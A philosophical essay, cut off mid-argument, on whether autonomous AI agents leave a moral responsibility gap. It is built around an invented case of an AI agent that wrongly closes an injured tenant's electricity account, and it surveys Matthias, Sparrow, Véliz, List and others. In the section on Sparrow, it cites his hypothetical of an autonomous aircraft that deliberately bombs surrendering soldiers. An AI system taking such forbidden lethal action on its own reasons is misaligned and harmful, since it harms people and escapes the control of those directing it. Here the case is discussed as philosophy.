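# The asymmetry problem: AI systems that affect people morally but cannot be held responsible

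## The problem and the terms it needs

The asymmetry problem is the claim that autonomous AI systems leave a structural deficit of moral responsibility for the harm they do, because they affect people, sometimes irreversibly, but cannot have obligations or deserve blame. On this view, technical safeguards, regulation and the usual procedures for delegating work do not close the deficit. Volodymyr Hlynskyi named the problem in a 2026 preprint. The problem extends an older debate about "responsibility gaps", which the philosopher Andreas Matthias opened in 2004 with an argument about machines that learn. A responsibility gap is a case in which blame for a harm would be fitting but nobody can rightly be blamed.

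### A closed electricity account

Suppose a letting company manages the electricity accounts for 4,000 flats and hands the work to an AI agent, meaning an AI system that carries out tasks with little or no human direction of each step. The agent opens accounts, pays bills, queries odd meter readings and closes accounts that nobody needs. One night it mistakes an occupied flat's account for a duplicate and closes it. The power goes off, a medical device in the flat stops working, and the tenant is permanently injured.

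A property manager switched the agent on. The letting company that employs the manager chose the product, a software firm built the agent, and a model developer trained the general-purpose AI model it runs on. Suppose too that all of them followed reasonable practice. The developer tested the model and published its known weaknesses. The software firm tried the agent on thousands of past accounts and found that it made fewer mistakes than clerks. The letting company checked those results and had the agent refer doubtful closures to a person. The property manager reviewed every closure the agent referred, but the agent did not refer this one.

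The tenant's file, which the agent could access, contained a note about the medical device. A clerk who closed the account with that note on the screen would have been careless, and the tenant could rightly have blamed the clerk.

In real cases, somebody has usually skipped a test or ignored a warning and is to blame. The invented case deliberately leaves out any such person, and some writers would object to that. *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* argues that ethical failures involving AI are fundamentally failures of governance, rooted in human design choices, even where opacity and limited control make it harder to say who is responsible. Anyone who holds that view will want to re-examine the letting company's decision to allow software to close accounts unsupervised. That suspicion is fair, but it is a doubt about whether everyone acted reasonably,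 and the philosophical question is what to think if they did.

### Causing a harm and being responsible for it

The causes of the injury are easy to identify. The agent closed the account, the property manager switched the agent on, and the agent would not have existed without the software firm and the developer. But identifying these causes doesn't settle whether anyone is morally responsible.

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press volume, uses an example to distinguish causal from moral responsibility. A scientist is carrying a glass tube of poison when a fly gets in her eye. She stumbles, the tube breaks and colleagues die. She caused the deaths, but few people would condemn her for them. If she instead belonged to a terrorist group and dropped the tube deliberately, she would cause the deaths in much the same way but would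 also be morally responsible for them. A person is morally responsible in this sense if they are the right target for praise or blame, reward or punishment, whether or not they receive any. The chapter adds that nobody is morally responsible for a harm in which they had no causal part, although that part may be as indirect as giving an order.

The stumbling scientist lacked control. In *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, Kneer and Christen (2024) call the underlying rule the control principle, which says that blame requires a certain measure of control over one's actions and their outcomes. In their example, a wheel comes off a moving car. The driver is blameless if she was driving responsibly, had the car checked regularly and could not have foreseen the failure. The people behind the electricity agent seem to be in much the same position as that driver. The main dispute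 in the literature is whether this comparison is sound, and the 2025 chapter itself denies that autonomous systems must leave a responsibility gap.

### Moral agents and moral patients

In software, "agent" means only that a system pursues tasks on its own, but the word can make it seem natural to blame the system for what it did. A moral agent is a being that can recognise moral reasons and act on them, and so can have obligations. A moral patient is a being that others can wrong, because its interests count for their own sake. Most adults are both. A dog is a moral patient because it feels pain, but it is not a moral agent. As *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* observes, nobody holds a dog responsible for knocking over a vase with its tail.

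An article on the website AIhub credits the distinction to the philosopher Luciano Floridi and defines patients more narrowly, as those whom others can harm but who cannot themselves answer for anything. That definition would exclude the tenant, whom others can plainly wrong, so the wider definition works better here. The article is more helpful in separating two senses of "autonomy". For Kant, autonomy was the capacity of rational beings to give themselves moral law, and it was the basis of their responsibility. For engineers, it means working without real-time human direction. The electricity agent is autonomous in the engineers' sense, but that does not show whether it is autonomous in Kant's.

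In the asymmetry problem, the party that cannot bear responsibility is the system that acts, not the person who gets hurt. These terms may lead readers to reverse the two, because "patient" suggests a victim and because Hlynskyi applies it to the AI system itself, on the ground that it too can suffer irreversible loss. That claim about software is contentious. The tenant is a full moral agent, who can demand an explanation and would owe one if the roles were reversed.

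The system's incapacity doesn't excuse the people behind it, either. In an opinion piece for the science magazine Undark (2026), a bioethicist warned that giving AI systems legal personhood would invite "responsibility laundering", in which people escape blame by shifting it to the machine. The asymmetry problem assumes that shifting blame this way is illegitimate. Since the system cannot be blamed, either someone else is to blame or no one is.

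### Four senses of "responsible"

The tenant might want several different things after the injury, and "responsibility" covers all of them.

Culpability means deserving blame for an act or outcome. It normally depends on what a person intended, knew or controlled. If the property manager had seen the note about the device and let the closure go through to save time, the manager would be culpable.

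Answerability means owing the harmed person an explanation, an acknowledgement or an apology. A person can owe these without being culpable. The letting company might owe the tenant an honest account of what happened and an expression of regret even if it did nothing wrong.

Liability is a legal duty to compensate or to accept a penalty. It often follows fault, but the law can also require payment from a party that took all reasonable care. So the tenant might receive money from an insurer but no apology, and still have no one to blame.

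A forward-looking duty is a duty to prevent harm, such as by testing the agent beforehand or protecting the other 3,999 flats afterwards. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* treats such duties as role responsibility, the duties that come with a position, and holds that they become more demanding when a system is hard to predict. A developer who cannot foresee a system's particular decisions has to think harder about what might go wrong. Someone who neglects such a duty may later deserve blame.

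### The four gaps

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argued that the debate since Matthias had treated several problems as one. They distinguished at least four gaps. The last column of the table below matches each gap to the senses just defined.

| Gap | What is missing | Example | Nearest sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culpability | A person who deserves blame for the harm | An avoidable crash involving an automated driving system, which nobody individually could predict or prevent | Culpability, with liability as its legal side |
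| Moral accountability | People who can explain their reasons and actions to one another | A doctor who cannot tell a patient the reasons for an AI-assisted diagnosis | Answerability |
| Public accountability | Public bodies that can explain their decisions to a public forum | A government that relies on private AI systems in its decision-making | Answerability, for holders of public office |
| Active responsibility | People who know their duty to prevent harm and have the ability and the will to fulfil it | Engineers or managers who look only at the technical benefits of AI | Forward-looking duty |

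The causes differ from gap to gap. Culpability gets harder to assign partly because so many people are involved. In the driving example, these include the driver, the car maker, the suppliers of its digital systems and machine learning, other drivers whose data feed the system, and the agencies that set standards, regulate traffic and license drivers. The system's behaviour may also change as it takes in new data, and its reasoning may be opaque even to its designers. As a result, each person may have a good excuse. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci insist, against Matthias, that learning machines did not create this gap, since bureaucracies and corporations were producing it long before.

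The accountability gaps have commercial and political causes as well as technical ones. Companies keep their systems closed to prevent industrial espionage and keep customers. In government, discretion has moved from case managers who dealt directly with citizens to programmers and data analysts, many of them in private firms. The paper cites Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality*, which describes contractors who could not or would not explain errors in systems that some US states used to allocate welfare benefits.

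The gap in active responsibility comes in two forms. Some people do not recognise their obligation, like a technology manager who believes that limiting a product's harm to users is not her job. Others recognise it but fail to meet it, like soldiers who know the law of war but lack the training to use a new weapon lawfully, or cannot resist pressure from their superiors.

Much of this list does not apply to the electricity case. There is no public accountability gap unless the landlord is a public body. There is no active responsibility gap, because everyone knew their duties and carried them out. Whether there is a moral accountability gap depends on whether anyone can reconstruct why the agent closed the account. The culpability gap remains, and good practice by the people involved cannot close it, because their good practice is the reason nobody is culpable.

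That result supports the argument in Da Silva's *Responsibility Gaps* (2024), a survey of the field, that putting all four problems under one label risks confusion, because a solution to one can leave another unsolved. Rules that require explainable AI may improve public accountability and do nothing about culpability. Similarly, with a complete log of the agent's reasoning, the tenant would know why the power went off but still have no one to blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci can reply that the senses affect one another in practice, since people who expect to explain themselves tend to take more care. That is plausible, but more care might prevent the next injury and would still leave no one responsible for this one.

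### When a missing culprit counts as a gap

A harm can occur without anyone being responsible for it and still not create a responsibility gap. If a storm had cut the tenant's power despite every reasonable precaution, the injury would be as bad, but there would be no gap. Da Silva explains why by defining a gap as a mismatch between the amount of responsibility that the leading theories allow anyone to assign, to individuals or groups, and the amount that somebody must bear according to robust intuitions. In the storm case, the second amount is zero, so there is no mismatch.

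Da Silva also reports a stricter test from the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, with three conditions: a "merely minimal agent" does something, no one is responsible for it, and a human being who had done the same thing would have been responsible. The tenant's case meets the first and third conditions, and the dispute is over the second. It meets the third because of the note in the tenant's file. Without the note, a clerk might have made the same mistake innocently, and the case would be more like the storm.

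Two other situations resemble a gap. In one, a culprit exists but nobody can find them. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* gives the example of stepping in chewing gum that a stranger dropped hours ago. The other is the problem of many hands, where responsibility is hard to assign because many people each contributed a little to an outcome. The chapter's example is the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which capsized off Zeebrugge on 6 March 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, nobody had checked them, and the ship's design was poor. According to the chapter, several people were responsible, but it is hard to know how responsible each of them was.

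Da Silva's survey uses the same ferry as a standard example of a responsibility gap, taken from the philosopher Philip Pettit. The official inquiry had found the company extremely sloppy, yet the courts could not identify any individual who was seriously enough at fault. The two readings rest on the same facts but differ on whether a gap requires that nobody be responsible, or only that the responsibility people can fairly assign adds up to less than the disaster warrants. It is clearest to keep "responsibility gap" for cases where nobody is responsible and to call any wider shortfall, in any sense of responsibility, a deficit. In these terms, the electricity case is designed to be a gap, while the ferry, on Pettit's reading, shows a deficit.

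### Where the name comes from

The term "deficit" also comes from Hlynskyi, whose preprint belongs to a larger project, the Axiomatic Theory of Tragic Subjecthood, which bases moral standing on the capacity for irreversible loss. In the abstract, Hlynskyi claims that autonomous AI agents can suffer such loss and expose others to loss, but cannot decide consciously or bear obligations. Hlynskyi proposes requiring that an identified person bear responsibility for whatever the system does. Hlynskyi also says there is a formal proof, but the abstract does not include its axioms or steps. Nor does the abstract specify which sense of responsibility is in deficit. It mentions obligations and accountability, but not blame, apology or compensation.

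Hlynskyi's preprint has not had the scrutiny that the older literature has. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci published in the journal *Philosophy & Technology*, and Da Silva in *Philosophy Compass*. The preprint is on Zenodo, an open repository that does not peer review what it hosts, according to Media Bias/Fact Check's *Zenodo*. OpenAIRE, the European open-science organisation, says Zenodo gives every upload a digital object identifier, so having one is not evidence of review.

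Hlynskyi makes stronger claims for the theory in some places than in others. In a companion paper, Hlynskyi offers it as a hypothesis about what several moral traditions have in common and explicitly declines to defend it as true. In a later preprint, Hlynskyi writes that the theory "has established" that a person who delegates a decision remains linked to the losses this made possible. The two statements are compatible if "established" means "derived from the axioms". But then a reader who doubts the axioms has no reason yet to accept the result, and the property manager who switched on the electricity agent could reasonably ask for a better reason to accept it.

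## A system that acts on others, may itself be harmed and cannot answer

A reader who doubts Hlynskyi's axioms can still examine what Hlynskyi takes AI systems to be like. Hlynskyi calls such a system an "operational agent" and makes three claims about it. It is a moral patient, because it can suffer irreversible loss. It cannot have obligations, because it cannot decide consciously. And it has effects in the world that expose other people to losses. (Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, use a nearly identical term for something else, a legal fiction for tracing culpability in AI systems.)

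The asymmetry problem depends almost entirely on the claim about obligations. It would arise even if the most doubtful claim, that the system is a moral patient, were false.

### Loss without experience

The electricity agent could lose its records of past work if the software firm erased them, or the model it runs on if the developer deleted every copy. Two cases unrelated to software help to show whether either loss would be bad for the agent.

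Suppose an arsonist burns down a library that held the only copies of some medieval manuscripts. The loss is irreversible, and the arsonist has wronged the owners and the readers, but hardly anyone would say that the arsonist has wronged the library. Philosophers distinguish direct duties, which are owed to a being itself, from indirect duties, which concern one thing but are owed to someone else. Nowak (2024), in *Death as the extinction of the source of value*, argues that nobody can properly understand moral status without this distinction. The duty not to burn a library is indirect, so a thing can suffer irreversible loss without being a moral patient.

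Suppose a vet kills a healthy dog under deep anaesthetic, for no good reason. The dog feels nothing and never learns what happened. Most people would still think that the vet wronged the dog, which means that a loss can count even if the one who suffers it never experiences it. The case supports Hlynskyi less than it seems to, because the dog lost a life that it would have gone on experiencing. It doesn't show that something with no capacity for feeling can lose anything for its own sake. The philosopher Minemura argues that death matters to the one who dies because it irreversibly ends the bodily processes, such as circulation and respiration, that make consciousness possible. A dog under anaesthetic still has those processes to lose, unlike a library, which never had them.

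Hlynskyi could reply that a library is not a subject, and that only a subject can suffer loss in the relevant sense. In the companion paper, he complains that current theories of moral status propose criteria for who deserves consideration without explaining what a subject must be. The complaint is reasonable, but if a thing has to be a subject before its losses count, then somebody has to show that the electricity agent is a subject without relying on its losses.

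Another argument for moral standing without experience appeals to autonomy. In *Once More Without Feeling*, Mogensen argues that there could be beings who have no welfare, so that nothing is good or bad for them, but whose autonomy still merits respect. If so, an AI system's autonomy might give it moral standing even if it feels nothing. But Hlynskyi defines the operational agent as something that cannot make conscious decisions. The two views might be compatible if autonomy requires neither consciousness nor obligations, though this would need a separate argument.

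As of late 2026, there is no accepted test for whether an AI system is a moral patient, and much of the disagreement is about what to do in the meantime. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, puts the burden of proof on anyone who thinks that algorithms feel, and finds no more evidence that they do than that rocks do. Jeff Sebo, Thomas Metzinger and others think that even a modest chance of consciousness calls for precaution. Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza want developers to build only systems that clearly lack moral status or clearly have it, and to treat them accordingly. Research on the question carries its own risk, since an experiment to find out whether a system is conscious could harm it if it is.

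Gunkel and Coeckelbergh (2026) object to the standard procedure for deciding moral status, which is to choose a property that confers it, check whether an entity has that property, and then decide how to treat the entity. They argue that this raises serious problems about how anyone could know the answers. They may be right, but Hlynskyi follows the same procedure, with irreversible loss as the property, and the library example shows that too many things have that property.

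### Why the system might be unable to have obligations

Hlynskyi argues that AI systems have no obligations because they cannot decide consciously. That follows only if all beings with obligations must be able to decide consciously. Véliz has given one of the most developed arguments for a similar claim.

Véliz borrows the zombie from the philosophy of mind, where it is a creature exactly like a human being except that it has no inner experience. A moral zombie gives to charity, protects the vulnerable, insults people and betrays them without feeling pity or remorse. Véliz concludes that it could not be a moral agent, because a moral agent has to act for moral reasons. A consideration can be a moral reason only for someone to whom it matters, and nothing matters to a being that feels nothing. Suppose someone asks a zombie to get off her foot because it hurts, and the zombie moves. If it has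 never felt pain, it is doubtful that her pain was its reason for moving. Véliz thinks algorithms are in the same position, since their "values" are at most items on a list with numerical weights.

On this view, the electricity agent could have read the note about the tenant's medical device and kept the account open, as a considerate clerk would, without acting out of concern for the tenant or for any other reason of its own.

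Robert Sparrow made a different argument, based on punishment, in *Killer Robots*, a 2007 article on autonomous weapons. He argued that to hold someone responsible is to regard them as a fitting target of blame, and therefore of punishment. That makes sense only if punishing them is at least conceivable, and Sparrow could not see how anyone would punish a machine. Bernáth (2021), who quotes and extends this argument in *Can Autonomous Agents Without Phenomenal Consciousness Be Morally Responsible?*, adds that blame is itself a mild punishment, which aims to make the wrongdoer feel shame or guilt. If someone you blamed calmly agreed that you had good reason to be angry, felt nothing and promised to do better, you would start to wonder what the point of blaming them was.

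Companies don't feel anything either, yet courts and regulators punish them by fining them or withdrawing their licences. If that is real punishment, the letting company could presumably punish its agent by withdrawing its permission to close accounts. Bernáth would answer that a company has conscious members, and that this seems to be a condition of its being responsible at all. A fine also costs people money that they care about, whereas nobody in or behind the agent's software suffers in that way when the agent loses a permission. Engineers train AI models with what they call rewards and penalties, but these are numbers that determine how training adjusts the model, and calling the penalties punishment assumes that the model minds them.

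Other writers argue that machines lack moral understanding. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser, whom Bernáth also quotes, argued in 2015 that an AI system cannot take a child's suffering as a reason for acting, because it has no beliefs or desires. Bernáth objects that many philosophers think beliefs and desires are just dispositions to behave in certain ways, which a machine could have, so the argument seems to rest on conscious awareness after all. *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* allows, for the sake of argument, that machines might have the control and knowledge that responsibility requires, but still finds that they do not seem to qualify as moral agents.

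Semler (2025) also concludes that existing AI systems are not moral agents, but rejects Véliz's central premise. In *On Artificial Moral Agency*, an Oxford doctoral thesis that Véliz co-supervised, Semler argues that a being could be a moral agent without any experience at all. Existing systems fall short, on this account, because they lack mental states and have only a minimal level of the moral competence that agency requires. Their incapacity might therefore be temporary, whereas on Véliz's view making a system more capable will never make it responsible unless it also comes to feel.

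Semler also lists ten capacities that different writers have said machines lack, including emotions, intentionality, authenticity and understanding. Clearly, more writers agree that today's AI systems aren't responsible than agree on any single reason why. That is a reason to be a little wary of Hlynskyi's "therefore", even if the conclusion is true.

### The case for a responsible machine

Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders published the best-known opposing view in 2004. They proposed that a system is a moral agent if it interacts with its surroundings, can change its state without an outside prompt, and can adapt. They called the result "mind-less morality". But they separated accountability from responsibility. As Véliz quotes them, an agent is accountable for a good or evil if it is the source, and responsible only if it also has the right intentional states. "Accountable" here means little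 more than that the agent did it, and does not involve owing anyone an explanation.

Véliz objects that morality is about evaluation, so identifying a moral agent already means treating it as a fit target for praise or blame. The disagreement is partly about words. If Floridi and Sanders are right and the electricity agent is a moral agent in their sense, the tenant can truthfully call it the source of the injury, but the tenant already knew that and still can't blame it. Their theory challenges the usual definition of moral agency but does not solve the asymmetry problem.

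Behavioural accounts go further. Dane Leigh Gogoshin argues that people's actual practices of praise and blame require much less than philosophers suppose, and that a robot able to follow moral rules could meet those requirements. Bernáth examines similar views, including Daniel Dennett's and Jaap Hage's, under the name "Extension Argument". The argument has two supports. The scientific support is Hage's contention that conscious experience as such has no effect on physical events, so its absence can't be a relevant difference between a machine and a person. The consequentialist support justifies blame by its results. If holding people responsible makes sense because it improves their behaviour, and holding machines responsible would improve theirs, then the practice should extend to machines. Bernáth thinks that the two supports are in tension and that neither is strong enough to outweigh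 the ordinary conviction that blame is for beings who can feel it.

After the accident in the electricity case, the software firm will want to change the agent so that it checks tenants' files more carefully. It can do this by retraining the model or rewriting its instructions, without anyone blaming the agent. If blaming a machine just means doing whatever improves its behaviour, blame is hard to distinguish from maintenance. Maintenance would protect the tenants of the other 3,999 flats, but it is not what the injured tenant wanted from someone responsible.

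The comparison with organisations makes a stronger case. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, modestly defines an intentional agent as something with states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like things to be, and the capacity to act on both. Firms and governments seem to meet this definition, since economists and political scientists have to ascribe goals and beliefs to them to explain what they do. A group sometimes holds a view that none of its members holds. List concludes that such groups are agents. In *Group Responsibility* (2019), he argues that organised groups can bear responsibility in addition to that of their members if the groups are also moral agents.

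List gives the example of the ferry company behind the Herald of Free Enterprise. Blaming the company itself for its sloppy procedures might have avoided a responsibility gap. List sees no reason in principle why an AI system could not be responsible in the same way. In one respect, an AI system is even more separate from the people around it than a company is, because a company can act only if some of its members act, while an AI system, once running, may need hardly any human input.

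List argues this tentatively, and only for AI systems that are moral agents as well as intentional ones. List wants regulators to allow autonomous systems in high-stakes work only if engineers have built them to function as moral agents or some arrangement transfers liability to someone else. A published reply, *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, objects that requiring "moral" AI is too onerous because it is technically difficult and there are other ways to check a system's quality. Neither List nor the reply claims that the electricity agent, as it stands, could answer to the tenant.

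Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, accepts that companies can be responsible but denies that machines can be. The argument is that responsibility requires control, which a person lacks if someone else has secretly implanted their beliefs and desires. Courtenage thinks every designed machine lacks control in the same way, because its designers determined the beliefs and desires it acts on. People also design companies, so the argument might seem to rule out corporate responsibility too. Courtenage replies that a company, unlike a machine, has human members and draws on their free choices.

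This explanation of why the comparison with companies might fail is good, but less secure than it looks. Courtenage concedes that a machine with a sufficiently abstract design might be free enough to be responsible, and a general-purpose AI model may be closer to that than the machines Courtenage had in mind. For example, nobody designed the electricity agent to believe that this particular account was a duplicate. But developers deliberately train such models to have certain aims and a certain manner, which is closer to implanting values than what most parents do. I would not want to rest the incapacity claim on either point, and Hlynskyi does not need to.

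### What current models change

People now direct AI agents largely in ordinary language, and can often persuade them by giving a reason. If the property manager had told the electricity agent that the tenant relied on a medical device, it would probably have kept the account open and could have explained why, even if no programmer had written a rule about medical devices. One of Véliz's arguments in 2021 was that you cannot persuade an algorithm with good reasons, because you can only program it. That no longer describes the systems companies use. The article was about earlier ones, which screened job applicants, played chess or found customers for dubious colleges.

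Véliz's point about rules also fits current language models poorly, because they don't work from lists of rules and exceptions. Her example is a programmer who wants a machine to avoid causing suffering and tells it never to make people cry. The machine then refuses to vaccinate children, so the programmer has to add an exception, and there is always another exception to add. Current models can discuss why vaccination is justified even if it makes children cry, raise considerations the user missed, and change their answer in response to a good objection. Semler's finding of minimal moral competence dates from January 2025, and models have improved a great deal since.

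Progress in AI has weakened arguments that rely on what machines can't do, so they are no longer a good defense of Hlynskyi's second claim. It has hardly affected arguments that rely on what machines can't feel, as Véliz's discussion of psychopaths helps to show. Psychopaths can be highly intelligent, discuss moral arguments and report what other people think is right or wrong. But according to Véliz, they are not full moral agents because they have no moral convictions of their own. An AI model might likewise reason fluently about morality without having any moral convictions.

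It might also be more than that, but conversation alone can't settle whether it is. Véliz allows that machines could one day resemble people so closely that caution would be appropriate, though probably only if they had bodies like ours. Someone who finds the requirement of a body arbitrary will think the question is more open than Véliz does.

Véliz and AIhub, like the Undark piece, warn that calling machines moral agents helps the people behind them escape blame. That danger is real and is a reason to be careful about calling machines responsible, but it has no bearing on whether they are. A guilty employee is still guilty even if the company uses them as a scapegoat for its own failures.

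As I read them, the arguments support the conclusion that no present AI agent has a good claim to be morally responsible. They don't rule out every possible machine, because whether a future one could be responsible depends on an unresolved dispute about feeling.

### What it takes to act on others

Hlynskyi's least controversial claim is that AI systems affect people, but it needs to be more precise. Storms affect people too, and a storm that cuts off someone's power leaves no responsibility gap. Zárdai (2023), in *Why Autonomous Agents Should Not Be Built for War*, uses "agent" so broadly that it covers acids, which dissolve things, and planets, which orbit suns. The asymmetry problem needs a narrower sense of "agent" that excludes acids but doesn't require that an agent can be held responsible, as a clerk can.

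The electricity agent meets List's definition of an intentional agent. It represented the account as a duplicate, had the goal of closing accounts that nobody needed, and acted on the two together. Semler would disagree, on the ground that existing AI systems have no mental states and therefore do not act intentionally. If so, the closure was behaviour rather than an action, which makes the case more like the storm. The two cases still differ, because the closure depended on how the agent handled information about the tenant, and would not have happened if it had handled the note properly. It therefore makes sense to ask what a clerk would have deserved for doing the same, while there is no such comparison for lightning.

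### Infants, dogs and companies

Being a moral agent and being a moral patient are separate questions, so there are four possible combinations.

| | Moral patient | Not a moral patient |
|---|---|---|
| **Moral agent** | An adult | A company, if List is right that groups can be moral agents |
| **Not a moral agent** | An infant; a dog; an AI agent, according to Hlynskyi | An AI agent, if it feels nothing and only beings with feelings can be moral patients; a library; a storm |

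Semler reports that the common view in the literature makes every moral agent a moral patient as well. Véliz holds it too. It would leave the top right cell empty, and the company is the awkward case, since people commonly treat companies as having duties but few would grieve for one for its own sake. (Companies also have legal personhood, but a legal status does not decide which cell something belongs in.)

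The bottom-left cell is more troublesome for Hlynskyi. Hlynskyi introduces the operational agent as a new class in moral theory, but a toddler with matches appears to meet the whole description, since a toddler can suffer irreversible loss, cannot have obligations and can burn down somebody's house. Courtenage explains that nobody holds a young child responsible because the child, who may act freely and on purpose, doesn't adequately understand what harm is or what harm will follow. Zárdai similarly observes that nobody treats dogs, dolphins and chimpanzees as responsible for what they do, although they are intelligent and social.

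Acting on others without being answerable is therefore quite common. List notes that Himmelreich's test for a responsibility gap, read literally, would also apply to the actions of animals. Both philosophers accept that some gaps are less worrying than others, so it is fair to ask why a gap involving software should be more worrying than one involving a dog.

Competence partly explains why AI agents are given consequential work when infants and dogs mostly are not. People keep infants and dogs away from most of this work because they would do it badly. The letting company gave its agent 4,000 electricity accounts to manage because the agent made fewer mistakes than clerks. In human beings, the abilities needed for that job usually come with the ability to answer for doing it badly, so an employer who hires a competent clerk usually gets someone who can be held responsible. An employer who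 uses an AI agent gets the competence without the ability to answer for mistakes.

People also deploy AI agents deliberately to do jobs that affect others, such as managing their electricity, whereas parents don't have children for that purpose. The nearest comparison is probably a working animal, such as a police dog, which someone trains and uses for tasks that may injure others. But a police dog normally has a handler close by who gives the commands and can call it off, while the electricity agent was meant to work without anyone standing by.

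The problem is worse with AI agents because they can harm many more people at once than a dog can. A software firm can sell the same agent to hundreds of letting companies, and its copies may then misread similar files in the same way in many buildings on the same night. Human clerks also make mistakes, but they don't usually all make the same one at once.

Finally, an AI agent has no natural guardian. A child has parents and a dog has an owner before any harm occurs, and people know roughly what is expected of parents and owners. The electricity agent has a developer, a software firm, a letting company and a property manager, each of whom controls part of what it does, and no long-standing custom settles which of them is responsible for it.

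List uses parenthood to make nearly the opposite point. Parents do much to shape their children but aren't normally responsible for what their adult children do, and by analogy the makers of an autonomous system needn't be responsible for what it does. The analogy omits that parents' responsibility shrinks because their children's own responsibility grows to replace it. An AI agent can become as independent as an adult while being no more able than an infant to answer for what it does. If its makers' responsibility shrinks as it becomes more independent, nothing replaces it, and this is what is new in the situation Hlynskyi describes.

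### Which of the claims the deficit needs

One way to find out which claims matter is to change them one at a time in the electricity case. In each version below, the tenant suffers the same injury and everyone in the background has taken reasonable care. The note about the medical device was available to read in every version except the storm.

| What cut off the power | Can others wrong it? | Can it bear responsibility? | Blame for the injury |
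|---|---|---|---|
| The AI agent as Hlynskyi describes it | Yes | No | Fitting, but nobody to bear it |
| The same agent, with nothing to lose for its own sake | No | No | Fitting, but nobody to bear it |
| A careless clerk | Yes | Yes | Falls on the clerk |
| An AI agent that can bear responsibility but has no interests | No | Yes | Falls on the agent |
| A storm | No | No | Not fitting |

The tenant's position would be the same if the agent were incapable of loss. Himmelreich's test for a responsibility gap does not depend on whether anyone could wrong the agent. Hlynskyi's first claim may matter for other questions, such as whether it is acceptable to delete the agent after the accident, but the asymmetry problem remains even if that claim is false.

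If the agent could bear responsibility, there would be no gap, just as there is none when a clerk replaces it. Whether the agent has interests makes no difference here either, assuming a being without interests could be responsible at all, which Véliz would deny.

Hlynskyi's second claim is that the system cannot bear obligations, but a system might have obligations without being responsible for breaking them. Semler distinguishes "deontic" moral agents, whose actions can be wrong, from "responsible" moral agents, whom others can properly hold responsible for their actions. Suppose the electricity agent were only a deontic agent. It would have had a duty to keep the tenant's power on and would have acted wrongly by closing the account, but the tenant still could not blame it. Hlynskyi's second claim would then be false as worded, and the gap would remain. The argument therefore needs only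 the weaker claim that the system cannot be responsible, whether or not it has duties.

Building AI agents that can be responsible might solve the problem, but nobody knows how to do that, and success could create a different problem. Zárdai argues about autonomous weapons that machines without humanlike capacities should not make life-and-death decisions, because they can't be responsible for them, and that machines with such capacities would be beings whom it is cruel to create for war. Managing electricity accounts is much less harsh than fighting a war, but if Véliz is right that responsibility requires the capacity to suffer, a letting company that wanted a responsible agent for this work would have to use a being that can suffer, and would owe that being something in return.

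## The argument that nobody is responsible, premise by premise

Two papers, one about machines that learn and the other about autonomous weapons, argue that sometimes none of the people behind a machine is responsible for the harm it causes. If that is true of the electricity agent, and the agent itself cannot be responsible, then nobody is responsible for the tenant's injury. Most later writing on responsibility gaps replies to one or both papers.

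### Matthias on machines that learn

The debate began in 2004 with Matthias's *The responsibility gap*, which described how people ordinarily assign responsibility for machines. A user who operates a machine as its maker intended is responsible for the results, but the maker is responsible if the machine has a flaw. If you burn your house down with an ordinary candle, you are responsible, but if the candle explodes, its maker is. The operating manual transfers control from maker to user because the user can learn from it what the machine will do. This manual can be unwritten, like the common understanding of candles. The practice rests on the rule that people are responsible for an action only if they know the particular facts surrounding it (the knowledge condition) and can freely choose among alternatives in light of those facts (the control condition).

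A machine that learns has no such manual. Matthias imagines a lift system in an office tower that adapts to the building's traffic and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The executive misses a meeting, at great cost. The manufacturer can truthfully reply that the system had changed its own settings since installation, so nobody at the factory could have predicted or prevented the delay. Better engineering cannot remove such errors, because a system that learns by trial and error while it works has to make some. Matthias also thought society could not do without these machines, and he concluded that there was a growing class of harms over which nobody had enough control to be responsible.

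The electricity agent may not learn on the job, but Matthias's point about neural networks applies even to a model whose training is finished. An engineer can't look up and correct the model's rule for recognising duplicate accounts, because nobody wrote one, and the developer finds out what the model will do mainly by testing it. Kiener (2025) adds that the best-performing AI systems tend to be the hardest to control and understand, although Kiener doesn't think "gap" is the best description of the problem.

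One of Matthias's examples counts against the conclusion. A NASA technician is steering a vehicle on Mars by remote control during a sandstorm, with radio signals that take 20 minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Nobody is responsible for the loss, and Matthias accepts this because society treats such cases as accidents and shares the cost. The executive's missed meeting looks like an accident too, and the paper gives no clear reason why only the lift case creates a responsibility gap.

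### Sparrow's process of elimination

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons and want to surrender. The aircraft has made no targeting error. It has reasons for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, but none that could justify it. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow considers three candidates for responsibility and rejects each.

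The programmers are responsible only if they were negligent. If they warned the buyers that the weapon might attack the wrong targets, the buyers accepted that risk. The more autonomous the weapon is, the more it can make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for the actions of children who have left home.

The commanding officer is a better candidate, because officers are already responsible for artillery shells that land off target. Sparrow accepts this comparison for weapons that are autonomous only in the sense of being unpredictable. But if a weapon really chooses its own targets, at some point it becomes unfair to hold the officer responsible for choices the officer did not control. The machine itself is not a candidate because nobody can punish it. Sparrow likens it to a child soldier, who is independent enough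 to escape a commander's control but not mature enough to be responsible.

The argument by elimination only partly applies to the electricity case. Da Silva notes that in some AI cases nobody has the kind of role that makes a military commander an obvious candidate for responsibility, and the property manager has little of an officer's authority. Unlike the bombing, the closure was a mistake, so the artillery comparison fits it fairly well. An officer who fires with due care and hits a farmhouse is responsible for the decision to fire, which may have been right. A claim that someone is responsible therefore needs to specify what they are responsible for.

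### The argument in six lines

Applied to the tenant, the two papers suggest an argument like this:

1. Blame for the tenant's injury is fitting.
2. The AI agent cannot bear that blame.
3. A human being is culpable for a harm only if they had control over it and knew, or should have known, about it.
4. No human being had both control and knowledge over this closure.
5. No group of human beings was culpable for it.
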